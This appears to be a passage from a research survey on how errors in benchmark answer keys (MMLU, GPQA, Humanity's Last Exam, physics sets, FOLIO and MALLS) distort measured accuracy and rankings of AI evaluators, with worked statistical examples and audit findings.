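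Tests of evaluators are now large enough that errors in the answer key can distort measured accuracy more than sampling error does. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), verifiers saw a question from MMLU-Pro, its options and the answer a solver had chosen, and judged whether that answer was correct. The experiment produced 413,562 valid judgments. If these were all independent, pooled accuracy would have a margin of error of at most 0.15 percentage points, far smaller than the bias that flipping even 1% of the labels would cause for a good verifier. They are not independent, because many concern the same questions, and one wrong key affects the measured accuracy of every verifier that judges an answer to that question.

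Asking the evaluator several times about each answer helps even less. Zhang and Martinez collected ten judgments per item from seven models. On the balanced part of their data, the ten carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments, because a model that misjudges an item once tends to misjudge it again. Even if the errors averaged out perfectly, the result would still be scored against the same flipped label.

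Label noise increases sampling error as well as causing bias. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) calculates how many noisy test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, assuming independent errors and a known rate of mislabelling. The number can be surprisingly low. For an evaluator with a true accuracy of 90% and 6.5% of labels flipped, the formula above implies that a tester who knows *e* and corrects for it needs about 1.9 times as many items as with a perfect key to get the same precision. Adding those items often costs less than having specialists check every key, but someone still has to determine *e*.

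### When rankings survive

Many readers of a benchmark care more about which evaluator is better than about the exact scores. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, 1 − 2*e* is positive, so an evaluator with higher true accuracy also has higher expected apparent accuracy. This requires that the evaluators face the same rate of flipped labels and that each one's errors are independent of the flips. Flipped labels also shrink the gap between evaluators' scores, so the test needs enough items to make it unlikely that chance reverses their order.

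*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noisy labels preserve the ranking of any two classifiers on any data only if the noise is uniform, symmetric and below a threshold, which is one half when there are two labels. Uniform means that every question has the same chance of a false label, and symmetric means that each false label is equally likely. Other kinds of noise may preserve a particular ranking, but this is not guaranteed in general.

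Wrong keys that cluster in hard questions can reverse the ranking of two evaluators, even if neither tends to share the key's mistakes. Suppose that half the answers in a test concern easy questions with perfect labels, and half concern hard questions where 20% of labels are flipped. Evaluator A is right on 90% of the easy half and 80% of the hard half, for a true accuracy of 85%. Evaluator B is right on 96% and 73%, for a true accuracy of 84.5%. The flipped labels lower their measured accuracies on the hard half to 68% and 63.8%, so A scores 79% overall and B scores 79.9%. B comes out ahead because the noise shrinks A's advantage on the hard questions from 7 points to 4.2, while B's 6-point advantage on the easy questions is unchanged.

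The effect of a faulty key also depends on which score is used. Suppose two imperfect critics replace the perfect one in the example of 1,000 answers. The careful critic catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 2% of right answers. The hasty critic catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 15% of right answers. Neither critic's verdict depends on whether an answer's label is flipped.

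| | Careful critic, true | Careful critic, apparent | Hasty critic, true | Hasty critic, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 90% | 42.7% | 80% | 45.0% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 2.1% | 15% | 15.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94% | 70.3% | 82.5% | 65.0% |

The hasty critic appears to catch more errors. More than half of the answers labelled "wrong" are in fact right, and a false alarm on one of these right answers counts as a catch. Comparing critics only on apparent errors caught therefore favours those that object too much.

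Balanced accuracy keeps the two in order. Menon (2016), in *Learning from noisy binary labels*, calls the corresponding error rate "corruption-immune", and a short calculation shows why. Let *a* be the share of answers labelled "wrong" that are really right, and *b* the share labelled "right" that are really wrong. Then

apparent balanced accuracy − ½ = (1 − *a* − *b*)(true balanced accuracy − ½)

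The multiplier is the same for every evaluator tested on the same answers, so their ranking stays the same even when right and wrong answers have different chances of a flipped label. This requires the flips to be unrelated to the evaluator's verdicts, both among right answers and among wrong ones. The scores still change. In this example the multiplier is 0.46, so the real gap of 11.5 points shrinks to 5.3, and a perfect evaluator would score 73%.

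### What corrected labels did to model rankings

The best-known test of these ideas on real labels comes from image recognition. Researchers had long treated label noise mainly as a problem for training. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) reviews methods for training on noisy labels and notes that their inventors all kept a set of correct labels for testing. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looks for errors in the test labels of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

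Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the given label, then showed each flagged item to five crowdworkers. In ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6%. For 1,428 of these, a majority agreed on the same replacement label. The researchers then rescored 34 existing models.

Correcting the labels left the ranking of models largely unchanged on the whole set, but nearly reversed it on the 1,428 corrected images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first of 34 to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The larger models had been reproducing the errors in the original labels, so their high scores dropped when the labels were corrected.

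The two results are consistent because the corrected images made up only 2.9% of the set once the researchers had removed those without a clear answer. To simulate a noisier set, they discarded correctly labelled images at random until the corrected ones formed a larger share. When that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the true labels, although the larger models stayed ahead on the original labels throughout. At that point, anyone choosing between the two by the original labels would have picked the less accurate model.

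The most dramatic figures warrant caution because the model that flagged suspect ImageNet labels was a ResNet-50, so a ResNet's prediction had already differed from the label on all 1,428 images. That may favour other ResNets over NASNet, but it is a less convincing explanation for a small ResNet beating a larger one. VGG-11 also beat the larger VGG-19 on the corrected images of another dataset, CIFAR-10.

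Newer work suggests that label errors still account for many of the best image models' apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored 103 models on 10,980 images. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the original errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

Northcutt and colleagues found that the larger models tended to err where the labels did, so the models' errors were not independent of the label errors. Without independence, a measured score gives only a range for the true one. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an example with 6% of labels wrong. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate from 5.5%, if all its errors coincide with label errors, to 6.5%, if none do. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the range is 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can appear more accurate.

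A faulty key can raise an evaluator's measured accuracy when the evaluator agrees with the wrong labels. Land and Bikel examined items with apparently wrong labels in benchmarks for judges and reward models. One leading reward model agreed with those labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers, and each agreement was scored as correct.

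## How often science keys are wrong, and why hard questions are worse

How far a faulty key distorts an evaluator's score depends on how many items are defective. Published defect rates for science benchmarks range from about 6% to 60%. Part of that range reflects real differences in quality, because harder benchmarks tend to have worse keys. Much of the rest comes from differences in who checked the items, which ones they checked and what they counted as an error, so a defect rate is hard to use without those details.

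### MMLU

The lowest figure comes from MMLU-Redux. Its 14 expert annotators looked up each question's original source where they could find it. An item counted as an error if it failed any of their checks, so an ambiguous question with a usable key counted the same as a question with a wrong key.

Gema and colleagues found errors in more than 9% of the questions they checked, but they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. They checked 100 questions from every subject, regardless of its size, so a fair estimate has to give larger subjects more weight. Suppose a benchmark has one subject with 150 questions, 57% of them defective, and another with 1,500 questions, 5% of them defective. Equal samples from the two would average 31% defective, although fewer than 10% of the benchmark's questions are defective.

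The 57% defect rate is correct for virology, MMLU's worst subject. About 30 of the 100 virology questions had a wrong key and about 15 were unclear. More than 20% of the sample was faulty in college chemistry and logical fallacies, and more than 10% in machine learning, human aging and several other subjects. If a chemistry test for evaluators is drawn from MMLU's college set, assuming a defect rate of 6.49% will understate the problem by a factor of three or more.

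Many of the wrong keys for MMLU's virology questions belong to simple questions, such as one that asks for the description of a pandemic, so difficulty does not explain the errors. Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when MMLU's compilers imported the questions, most of which came from a textbook.

### GPQA

Expert checking was part of writing GPQA. An expert in the writer's field tried to answer each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a second expert tried the revised version. Three non-experts also tried it. The experts earned nearly $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours of paid time in all.

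The experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time across all the questions collected, before any filtering. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert admitted making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

That leaves 26%, which is not the same thing as a defect rate. Let *d* be the share of defective questions, *p* the chance that an expert agrees with the key on a sound question, and *q* the chance that an expert agrees with it on a defective one. Then

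agreement = (1 − *d*)*p* + *dq*

The agreement rate between experts and the key depends on how many keys are defective, how often experts match a sound key, and how often they match a defective one, so it cannot determine the defect rate alone. An agreement rate of 74% implies a defect rate of 26% if experts always match sound keys and never match defective ones. It is equally consistent with a defect rate of 11% if experts miss a fifth of the sound questions and match defective keys a quarter of the time, as they would by guessing among four options. The 26% is an upper limit only if the mistakes experts made on sound questions and did not acknowledge outnumber their chance matches with defective keys. That seems likely on questions this hard, but the agreement rate cannot confirm it.

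Most developers report scores on a smaller set, GPQA Diamond. It includes a question only if both experts chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Requiring two agreements removes most defects if the experts err independently. Suppose that 20% of the original questions are defective, and that each expert chooses the keyed answer on 85% of sound questions and 25% of defective ones. Both experts then agree with the key on 72% of the sound questions and 6% of the defective ones, so only about 2% of the questions that pass are defective. If the experts tend to share the writer's misconception and each choose the keyed answer on 60% of defective questions, about 11% of the questions that pass are defective.

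One of GPQA's creators guesses that such false agreement is rare. Checking this would require the writer and both experts to discuss each question together, which would be expensive.

Solvers' high scores are indirect evidence that few GPQA Diamond keys are defective. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a best result of 95.45% as of September 2026, or nine misses on 198 questions, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls the benchmark clearly saturated. A solver that matches 189 keys leaves little room for defects, unless it has learned the keys themselves. Land and Bikel used a statistical method to flag six of 165 Diamond questions where strong solvers converged on an option other than the key. They still counted all six keys as correct, since only specialists could overrule them and GPQA's writers had designed the distractors to look plausible. A defect rate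 of a few percent is a reasonable guess for Diamond, but not a measurement.

### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's reviewers checked less. They did not have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes, according to Phan and colleagues.

FutureHouse noticed errors in HLE's biology and chemistry questions when it tested its literature-research agents on them, and then brought in experts in both fields. In July 2025 it reported that evidence in peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 points) of the text-only questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

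Phan and colleagues, the benchmark's own team, responded with a new review that put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. Most of the gap between that 18% and FutureHouse's 29% comes from the counting rule. Under the one-dissenter rule, the team's figure is 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's interval. The two groups also reviewed somewhat different questions, since the team's set included health and FutureHouse's left out questions with images.

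The standards also differ, since FutureHouse compared answers with published evidence, while the benchmark team counted experts who disagreed. Either method can go wrong, because a published paper may contradict a correct answer and a panel of experts may not know the paper that refutes a wrong one. For tests of evaluators, it is probably safer to plan with the higher figure. If even one competent specialist rejects a key, an evaluator that also rejects it has not clearly made a mistake, and somebody needs to check the item before counting the verdict against the evaluator.

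Zhai and colleagues, at Alibaba, reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts, and passed 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two outside teams independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and the in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions, and the other 689 remain uncertain.

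Only 27% of HLE passed as written, but that doesn't mean the other 73% had wrong keys. The revisions cover faults in the question, the answer or the worked solution, and even a notation error can count if it changes the meaning. The auditors attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In other fields, they put doubtful questions in the uncertain group because they saw no reliable way to settle them.

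The change in models' scores after the repairs gives a rough estimate of how many questions had a serious fault. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average across the benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the items that had an error in the question or answer. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those items, they make up about a quarter of the benchmark (7/30 is 23% and 10/40 is 25%). This is between the benchmark team's 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, although it covers every field. The estimate may be too high or too low, because repairs can also make a question easier. The auditors also knew the models' answers. If this swayed them, they may have changed some keys towards those answers, which would raise scores whether or not the new keys are right.

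### Physics benchmarks

In September 2026, a team led from Yale and the trading firm Jump published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, which re-grades six physics benchmarks. Three draw on existing exercises and exams. Specialists wrote the other three from scratch: HLE's physics questions, CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory), and CritPt (research-level challenges).

For four of the benchmarks, reviewers checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had missed on every attempt. The table gives a minimum because it leaves out any defects in the other questions. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers checked every question they took on, regardless of how the model had answered. Defects include faults in the question or the reference answer, but not in the grading.

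| Benchmark | Origin | Questions in the set | Questions checked | Defective | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | exercises and exams | 100 | 56 | 13 | at least 13% |
| UGPhysics | exercises and exams | 100 | 22 | 18 | at least 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | exercises and exams | 100 | 74 | 26 | at least 26% |
| CritPt | specialists | 56 | 56 | 21 | 38% |
| HLE physics | specialists | 202 | 98 | 86 | at least 43% |
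| CMT-Benchmark | specialists | 50 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The three benchmarks with new, harder questions have the highest defect rates. Students have usually had years to find errors in a textbook exercise, while only one or two people may have read a new research-level question. Specialists may also leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them. The published examples from CritPt and CMT-Benchmark both concern missing conventions or conditions.

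The CritPt audit gives no rate of wrong keys, because CritPt's official answers are not public and the reviewers could not check them. The 21 errors they found are faults in the wording of the challenges. Besides these, the reviewers found only five challenges that the solver got wrong through its own mistakes.

Those faults also explain less of the rise in scores than they seem to. GPT-5.6-Sol had a published score of 32.3% on all 70 CritPt challenges and reached 87.5% on the 54 that the reviewers repaired or kept. But before any repair, it scored 82.6% on the 56 challenges they examined when graded against answers that the team's own specialists had derived. The team attributes most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Errors in the official answers could also have contributed, and nobody outside the benchmark can rule that out. In a separate audit cited in the same paper, Anthropic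 obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, which suggests that the count of 21 is not inflated.

On HLE physics, the reviewers were doctoral students who saw the solver's response and an AI's preliminary review before they decided, which could have biased them towards the solver. Two reviewers looked at 84 of the 98 questions and labelled 24 differently. For 13 of those 24, one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the solver, and a third review decided between them. Even if all 13 had been the solver's fault, the benchmark would still be to blame for about three quarters of the misses.

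Yeadon and colleagues found 16 bad reference answers among 99 HLE physics questions, a much lower rate than in the re-grading. But they chose questions that need several steps of reasoning and have an exact answer, and they didn't count questions with more than one defensible answer, which the re-grading does. Some of the wrong answers should have been easy to catch. For example, one key in the re-grading gives −√2 for a ratio between two quantities that can never be negative.

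### Why defects gather among the misses

Reviewers found defects in at least 43% of HLE's physics questions, but in 88% of those that GPT-5.6-Sol missed. Some difference is expected, because a competent solver usually gets sound questions right and misses defective ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has occurred, can be used to calculate how large the difference should be.

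A solver "misses" an item when its answer differs from the key, whether or not the solver is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items are defective, and a solver misses 45 of those 50. If it also misses 10% of the 950 sound items, that adds 95 misses, so defective items make up 45 of its 140 misses, or 32%. If a better solver misses the same number of defective items but only 2% of the sound ones, or 19, defective items make up 45 of its 64 misses, or 70%.

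In general, if *d* is the share of defective items and a solver misses a share *m* of the defective items and *n* of the sound ones, then

share of misses that are defective = *dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)*n*)

Before the solver answers, the odds that an item is defective are *d* to 1 − *d*, here 1 to 19. A miss multiplies those odds by *m*/*n*, which is 9 for the weaker solver and 45 for the stronger one. The following table keeps *m* at 90% and gives the share of misses that fall on defective items.

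| Sound items that the solver misses | 1% of items defective | 5% defective | 20% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 9% | 31% |
| 10% | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 2% | 31% | 70% | 92% |
| 1% | 48% | 83% | 96% |

Even when only 1% of a benchmark's questions are defective, those questions account for nearly half of the answers marked wrong if the solver is strong enough. A critic has to find the solver's real errors among those answers.

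The re-grading offers a check on the assumed 90%. On HLE physics, GPT-5.6-Sol missed on average 53% of the original 202 questions and 21% of the 116 that remained after the team removed the defective ones. Misses on those 116 account for about 12 of the 53 percentage points, so the solver must have missed about 95% of the defective questions, which make up 77% of its misses. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, also missed about 95% of the defective questions, but it missed 61% of the others as well, so defective questions make up only 54% of its misses. Bayes' rule predicts a difference in this direction, but the comparison somewhat exaggerates its size because the reviewers looked for defects only where GPT-5.6-Sol had failed.

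Solvers match defective keys more often on easier benchmarks. Gema and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% overall on MMLU's virology set and 91% on its sound items. Since 57% of the items were defective, the model must have missed roughly 63% of the defective ones. Vendrow and colleagues found 30 faulty questions in the arithmetic set SVAMP, but the average solver had missed only about half of them. The intended reading of a simple word problem is often easy to guess, and solvers may have memorised old keys. Either would reduce the share of misses that fall on defective items, but strong solvers miss so few sound items that defective ones can still account for most of their misses. In virology, they accounted for around nine in ten of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's misses.

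A medical audit found the same pattern using a different method. *From Small to Large* (2026) had twelve models answer a set of medical questions, then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge the answer keys for 612 of them without seeing the models' answers. On 94 of these questions, all twelve models disagreed with the key and at least eight chose the same alternative. Opus's objections to the question stood after a second look in 59 of those 94 cases (63%), compared with 66 of the other 518 (13%). In 45 of the 59, Opus's own answer matched the one most of the models had chosen.

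A model judged the keys in that audit, and it may share the solvers' mistakes even though it could not see their answers. Clinicians have yet to review the flagged questions. Removing all 125 of them raised every solver's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking, so defects that explain many of the hardest misses can still have little effect on which solver comes first.

### Benchmarks that keep only what models fail

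To keep HLE hard, Phan and colleagues admitted a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. Bayes' rule applies to this filter too. Because the benchmark contains only questions the models missed, its defect rate before any later review is the share of those questions that are defective.

Suppose 5% of the submitted questions are defective and a question stays in the test only if each of five models misses it. Also suppose each model misses 90% of the defective questions and 50% of the sound ones. If their misses are independent, all five miss 59% of the defective questions but only 3% of the sound ones. About half of the questions that stay are then defective.

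In practice, models tend to miss the same sound questions, because some are hard for all of them. At the other extreme, if the five always missed the same sound questions, half of those questions would survive and only about 6% of the benchmark would be defective. A real filter falls between the two extremes. Adding models makes the surviving questions harder and their keys less trustworthy, unless the models are so similar that the extra ones make no difference.

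Expert review then has to remove the defective questions that pass the filter. If half the questions are defective before review, a review that catches half of those and rejects no sound questions still leaves a third of the benchmark defective. A five-minute check of a research-level question may do worse than that. FutureHouse blamed the errors it found in HLE on the incentives behind the benchmark's construction. Contributors who want a question accepted have to make the models fail, and a wrong answer key achieves this just as a difficult question does.

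GPQA's writers also wanted questions that capable outsiders would get wrong, so they faced a similar selection effect. For the Diamond set, GPQA guarded against this by requiring other specialists to reach the keyed answer themselves. A wrong key makes outsiders more likely to miss a question, but it also makes it much less likely that two specialists will choose the keyed option. HLE's reviewers, by contrast, did not have to solve the questions.

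The same selection happens again whenever a strong solver takes the test. HLE's filter raised the share of defective questions in the benchmark, and because GPT-5.6-Sol answered most of the sound questions correctly, the share is even higher among the questions it missed. Researchers may collect these misses as errors for a critic to find. If they keep only the questions on which other strong models' answers also differ from the key, they apply the same filter a third time.

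### Real errors that remain

These figures don't justify treating all of a strong solver's remaining misses as noise. In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues criticized developers for retiring benchmarks such as GSM8K once models reached about 95%, on the assumption that the last 5% consisted of bad labels. Their cleaned versions, called platinum benchmarks, are meant to make a perfect score possible, so that every remaining miss is the solver's own error.

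On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures were label noise. But on most of them, no model of the time got everything right even after the clean-up. Many models failed to see that when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", "it" is the coffee. Some failures were systematic. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. An evaluator's developer would want to know whether it catches such errors, but in the original benchmarks they were mixed in with the faulty labels.

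The cleaned sets still have defects. Because the researchers inspected only questions where a model's answer differed from the key, they could not find a wrong key that every model matched, or an ambiguous question that every model read as the writer intended. An expert working with Truong and colleagues later found 16 invalid questions that the clean-up had missed, although that team also counts grading faults. Checking only these disagreements finds many defects with little work because defects are concentrated there, but it gives only a lower bound on the total.

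Newer models than those of January 2025 still make real errors on harder material. On the 116 HLE physics questions left after the re-grading, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 79%, and on 19 of them it gave an acceptable answer in at most one of four attempts. One of these 19 is about where the fragments of a projectile land after it explodes in flight. All four attempts applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points, but the rule holds for positions at a single instant, and the fragments can land at different times. On another question, three of the four attempts copied a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. The paper is correct, so an evaluator that only looked up the formula would have approved the mistake.

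## Logic questions, where a label can be checked by computer

Checking a science key usually takes a specialist, because the answer depends on facts outside the question. A logic question gives some premises and a conclusion, and the solver has to decide whether the premises make the conclusion true, make it false, or leave it open ("unknown"). The answer in the key, which logic papers call the inference label, should follow from the text alone, so a computer program can check it. Logic keys still contain errors. About one label in twelve is wrong in the validation set of FOLIO, a well-known logic benchmark that experts wrote by hand.

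### How a program tests a label

Automated theorem provers and similar programs ("provers") work on formulas, not sentences. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) sets out the usual test. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be the premises as formulas and ψ the conclusion.

- The label is "true" if φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes all of it true at once.
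- The label is "false" if φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ∧ ψ is unsatisfiable.
- The label is "unknown" if both are satisfiable.

The program must also check that the premises are consistent. If they contradict each other, adding either the conclusion or its negation produces an unsatisfiable formula, so the program would label every conclusion both true and false.

Provers rarely get this computation wrong. Errors are more likely in the earlier step, when a person or a model translates each sentence into first-order logic, a formal language with predicates such as Sings(*x*), connectives such as ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"), and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is").

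### One phrase, two labels

An invented item has three premises: everyone in the club either sings or dances, Mara is in the club, and Mara sings. Its conclusion is that Mara does not dance.

*S* stands for "Mara sings" and *D* for "Mara dances". The first two premises give "*S* or *D*", which in English can mean that exactly one is true (exclusive, *S* ⊕ *D*) or that at least one is (inclusive, *S* ∨ *D*). Since Mara sings, only two situations need checking, one where she also dances and one where she doesn't.

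| Situation | Exclusive reading | Inclusive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mara sings and does not dance | possible | possible |
| Mara sings and dances | impossible | possible |
| Label for "Mara does not dance" | true | unknown |

A prover reaches the same labels by checking for contradictions. It adds *D*, the opposite of the conclusion, to the premises. On the exclusive reading, *S*, *D* and *S* ⊕ *D* cannot all hold, so the label is "true". On the inclusive reading, *S* and *S* ∨ *D* are consistent with both *D* and ¬*D*, so the label is "unknown". Each label is correct for its translation, so whoever translated the first sentence chose the label, perhaps without noticing. An evaluator that took the other reading will be marked wrong.

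An ambiguous sentence does not always make the label ambiguous. If the third premise were "Mara does not sing" and the conclusion were "Mara dances", the label would be "true" on both readings.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared FOLIO's sentences with its published formulas and found no consistent treatment of "either ... or". The formula for "an animal is either a rabbit or a squirrel" allows an animal to be both, while the one for "Ben is either from The Simpsons or funny" does not allow Ben to be both. Most people would probably read each sentence the opposite way.

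Unstated background facts can change a label in the same way. Olausson and colleagues give a FOLIO item whose premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, that a person who gains knowledge becomes smarter, and that Harry has read the book *Walden*. The answer key marks the conclusion that Harry is smarter than before as true. When GPT-4 translated the premises, a prover returned "uncertain" because no formula stated that Harry is a person or that *Walden* is a book. The text calls *Walden* a book, so omitting that was a mistake. But readers have to assume that Harry is a person, so a strict reader could defend "unknown".

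### The audit of FOLIO and MALLS

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, 2026) checked two datasets used to test translation from English into logic. FOLIO's validation set has 275 instances, made up of 73 stories, each a group of premises, and 202 conclusions about them. Every instance has an English text and a formula, and every conclusion also has a label. MALLS has about 28,000 single sentences with formulas, all generated by GPT-4, and no inference labels. From MALLS, they checked the first 100 sentences of the test set, which the dataset's creators had described as checked by people.

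Two reviewers with training in logic, a doctoral student and a research fellow, each took half of the instances and then checked the other's half. They disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO instances and 7% of MALLS instances. They disagreed about whether the sentence was ambiguous for 10.2% of FOLIO instances and 13% of MALLS instances. They discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

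| | FOLIO (275) | MALLS (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – with faulty syntax | 29 (10.5%) | 3 (3%) |
| – with the wrong meaning | 88 (32.0%) | 39 (39%) |
| Ambiguous sentence | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| Ambiguous sentence and wrong formula | 37 (13.5%) | 19 (19%) |

A program can often detect faulty syntax, such as unbalanced brackets and misspelt predicates, but a formula with the wrong meaning can look normal. In one MALLS sentence, a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities. GPT-4's formula reverses the condition, so that every relaxing vacation has scenery and activities.

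The reviewers called a sentence ambiguous if it had several defensible formulas that were not equivalent. Besides "either … or", a common source of ambiguity was "some" with a plural noun. "Some pets are not mammals" can mean at least one such pet or at least two, and FOLIO's own formulas use both readings. If the premises mention a single pet lizard, the sentence's label is "true" on the first reading and "unknown" on the second. Another common case was "X if P", which can mean that P is one sufficient condition for X or that P is the definition of X.

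The finding that many formulas are wrong is fairly reliable. The reviewers initially disagreed about the correctness of about 25 FOLIO instances, but even if all of those formulas were counted as correct, a third of the formulas would still be wrong. The reviewers also found no wrong formulas among 213 student translations that a textbook's grading software had already validated, so they were probably not just being too strict. The count of ambiguous sentences is much less reliable, because the reviewers disagreed about roughly 28 FOLIO instances and ended up classifying 49 as ambiguous.

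The 42.5% figure needs care because a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. Stories average about six sentences, so the validation set has around 640 sentences. If each faulty instance contained only one faulty sentence, 18% of the sentences would be wrong.

### Wrong formulas and wrong labels

Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 inference labels, which they give as 8.4% of the dataset. That percentage is a share of the 202 conclusions, the only instances with labels. The corrections would be 6.2% of all 275 instances, but that total includes the stories, which have no labels to correct.

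There were 117 wrong formulas but only 17 wrong labels. A wrong formula often leaves the label correct, because FOLIO's writers could judge the conclusion from the English or because the faulty part doesn't affect the conclusion. Wrong labels distort the scores of evaluators that judge whether a solver's "true", "false" or "unknown" is right, while wrong formulas distort the scores of evaluators that judge whether a formula is a good translation.

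For the labels, the earlier formula for the share of flipped labels needs a small change, because a solver now has two ways to be wrong instead of three. With *w* again the share of wrong keys and *s* the solver's true accuracy, it becomes

*e* = *w*(*s* + (1 − *s*)/2) = *w*(1 + *s*)/2

If 8.4% of the labels are wrong (*w*) and the solver is right 90% of the time, the labels misgrade 8.0% of the solver's answers (*e*). A perfect evaluator would then score 92% and would appear to catch only 56% of the solver's errors.

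If a translator always produced a correct formula and an evaluator rightly approved every one, the evaluator would still score at most 57.5% on the original FOLIO, because 42.5% of the formulas would not match the published ones.

Brunello and colleagues measured the effect on models that translate sentences into logical formulas. They gave each model a sentence and a list of predicates with their meanings, and counted its formula as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula.

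| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

The gains range from 11 to 23 points, and the strongest model, Gemma, gained the most on both datasets. The three models scored within 3.4 points of each other on the original FOLIO formulas, but Gemma led by nearly 13 points on the corrected ones. Some of the improvement may come from the corrected list of predicates that the models also received in the second test, since a cleaner list makes translation easier.

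None of these gains concerns true-or-false answers. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) summarises the audit by saying that "corrected labels" moved measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. A reader who took these to be inference labels would greatly overestimate how much the 17 wrong labels could distort a test of evaluators that judge answers.

### When the prover and the key disagree

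Z3, one of the most widely used provers, produced a label that differed from FOLIO's 18% of the time when run on the dataset's original formulas. Brunello and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to faulty formulas. In about 2% of cases, the label held only with background knowledge that the text does not state.

If the 18% refers to the 202 conclusions, Z3's output differed from FOLIO's label in about 36 cases. At most 17 of those labels can be wrong, so where the two differed, Z3's output was wrong at least as often as it was right. A developer who replaced FOLIO's labels with Z3's output would correct at most 17 labels and make most of the other 19 wrong.

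Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Beyond Correctness* that when a translation and a label conflict, a program cannot determine which is wrong. Their system uses GPT-4o to translate a question and a model's reasoning about it, then uses a prover to check each step. If the prover's verdict on the conclusion contradicts the answer key, the system translates again, making up to three attempts in all. This is reasonable when the key is correct, but when it is wrong, a translation can pass only if it contains a mistake that happens to match the key.

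A similar procedure may explain why counts of FOLIO's wrong labels differ so much.

| Check of the validation set | Method | Labels in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues, 204 examples | ran a prover on the published formulas, then checked conflicts by hand | 8 (3.9%) |
| Ni and colleagues, 203 examples | ran a prover and had models repair formulas that conflicted with the label | 1.5% |
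| Brunello and colleagues, 202 conclusions | reviewers corrected the formulas and labels, then ran a prover | 17 (8.4%) |

Olausson and colleagues excluded 22 of their 204 examples. Eight had a label that conflicted with the formulas, four had unbalanced brackets, and ten had different numbers of premises and formulas. Papers sometimes cite the 22 as if all of them had wrong answers. Olausson and colleagues also used an early release of FOLIO, so their examples differ slightly from those in the later audits.

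Ni and colleagues confirmed 154 labels with the published formulas and another ten after repairing them, while 39 remained unresolved. Their models kept repairing a formula until the prover returned the expected label, so a repaired formula is weak evidence that the label was right. The 1.5% figure is best read as a minimum, both for this reason and because nearly a fifth of the set was unresolved. In the training set, they reported potential label errors in 3.8% of 1,001 examples and left 304 unresolved.

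Zheng and colleagues found seven mislabelled examples in FOLIO's training set while examining their system's failures. In the one they describe, the published formula for a premise implies that every professional with a high win ratio is one of the "Big 3", which is not what the sentence means. They suspect that this formula produced the wrong label. If so, the label follows from the formula, and a prover would confirm the wrong label as correct.

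### What agreement proves

A prover can confirm that a label follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean what the sentences mean, because its input contains only the formulas.

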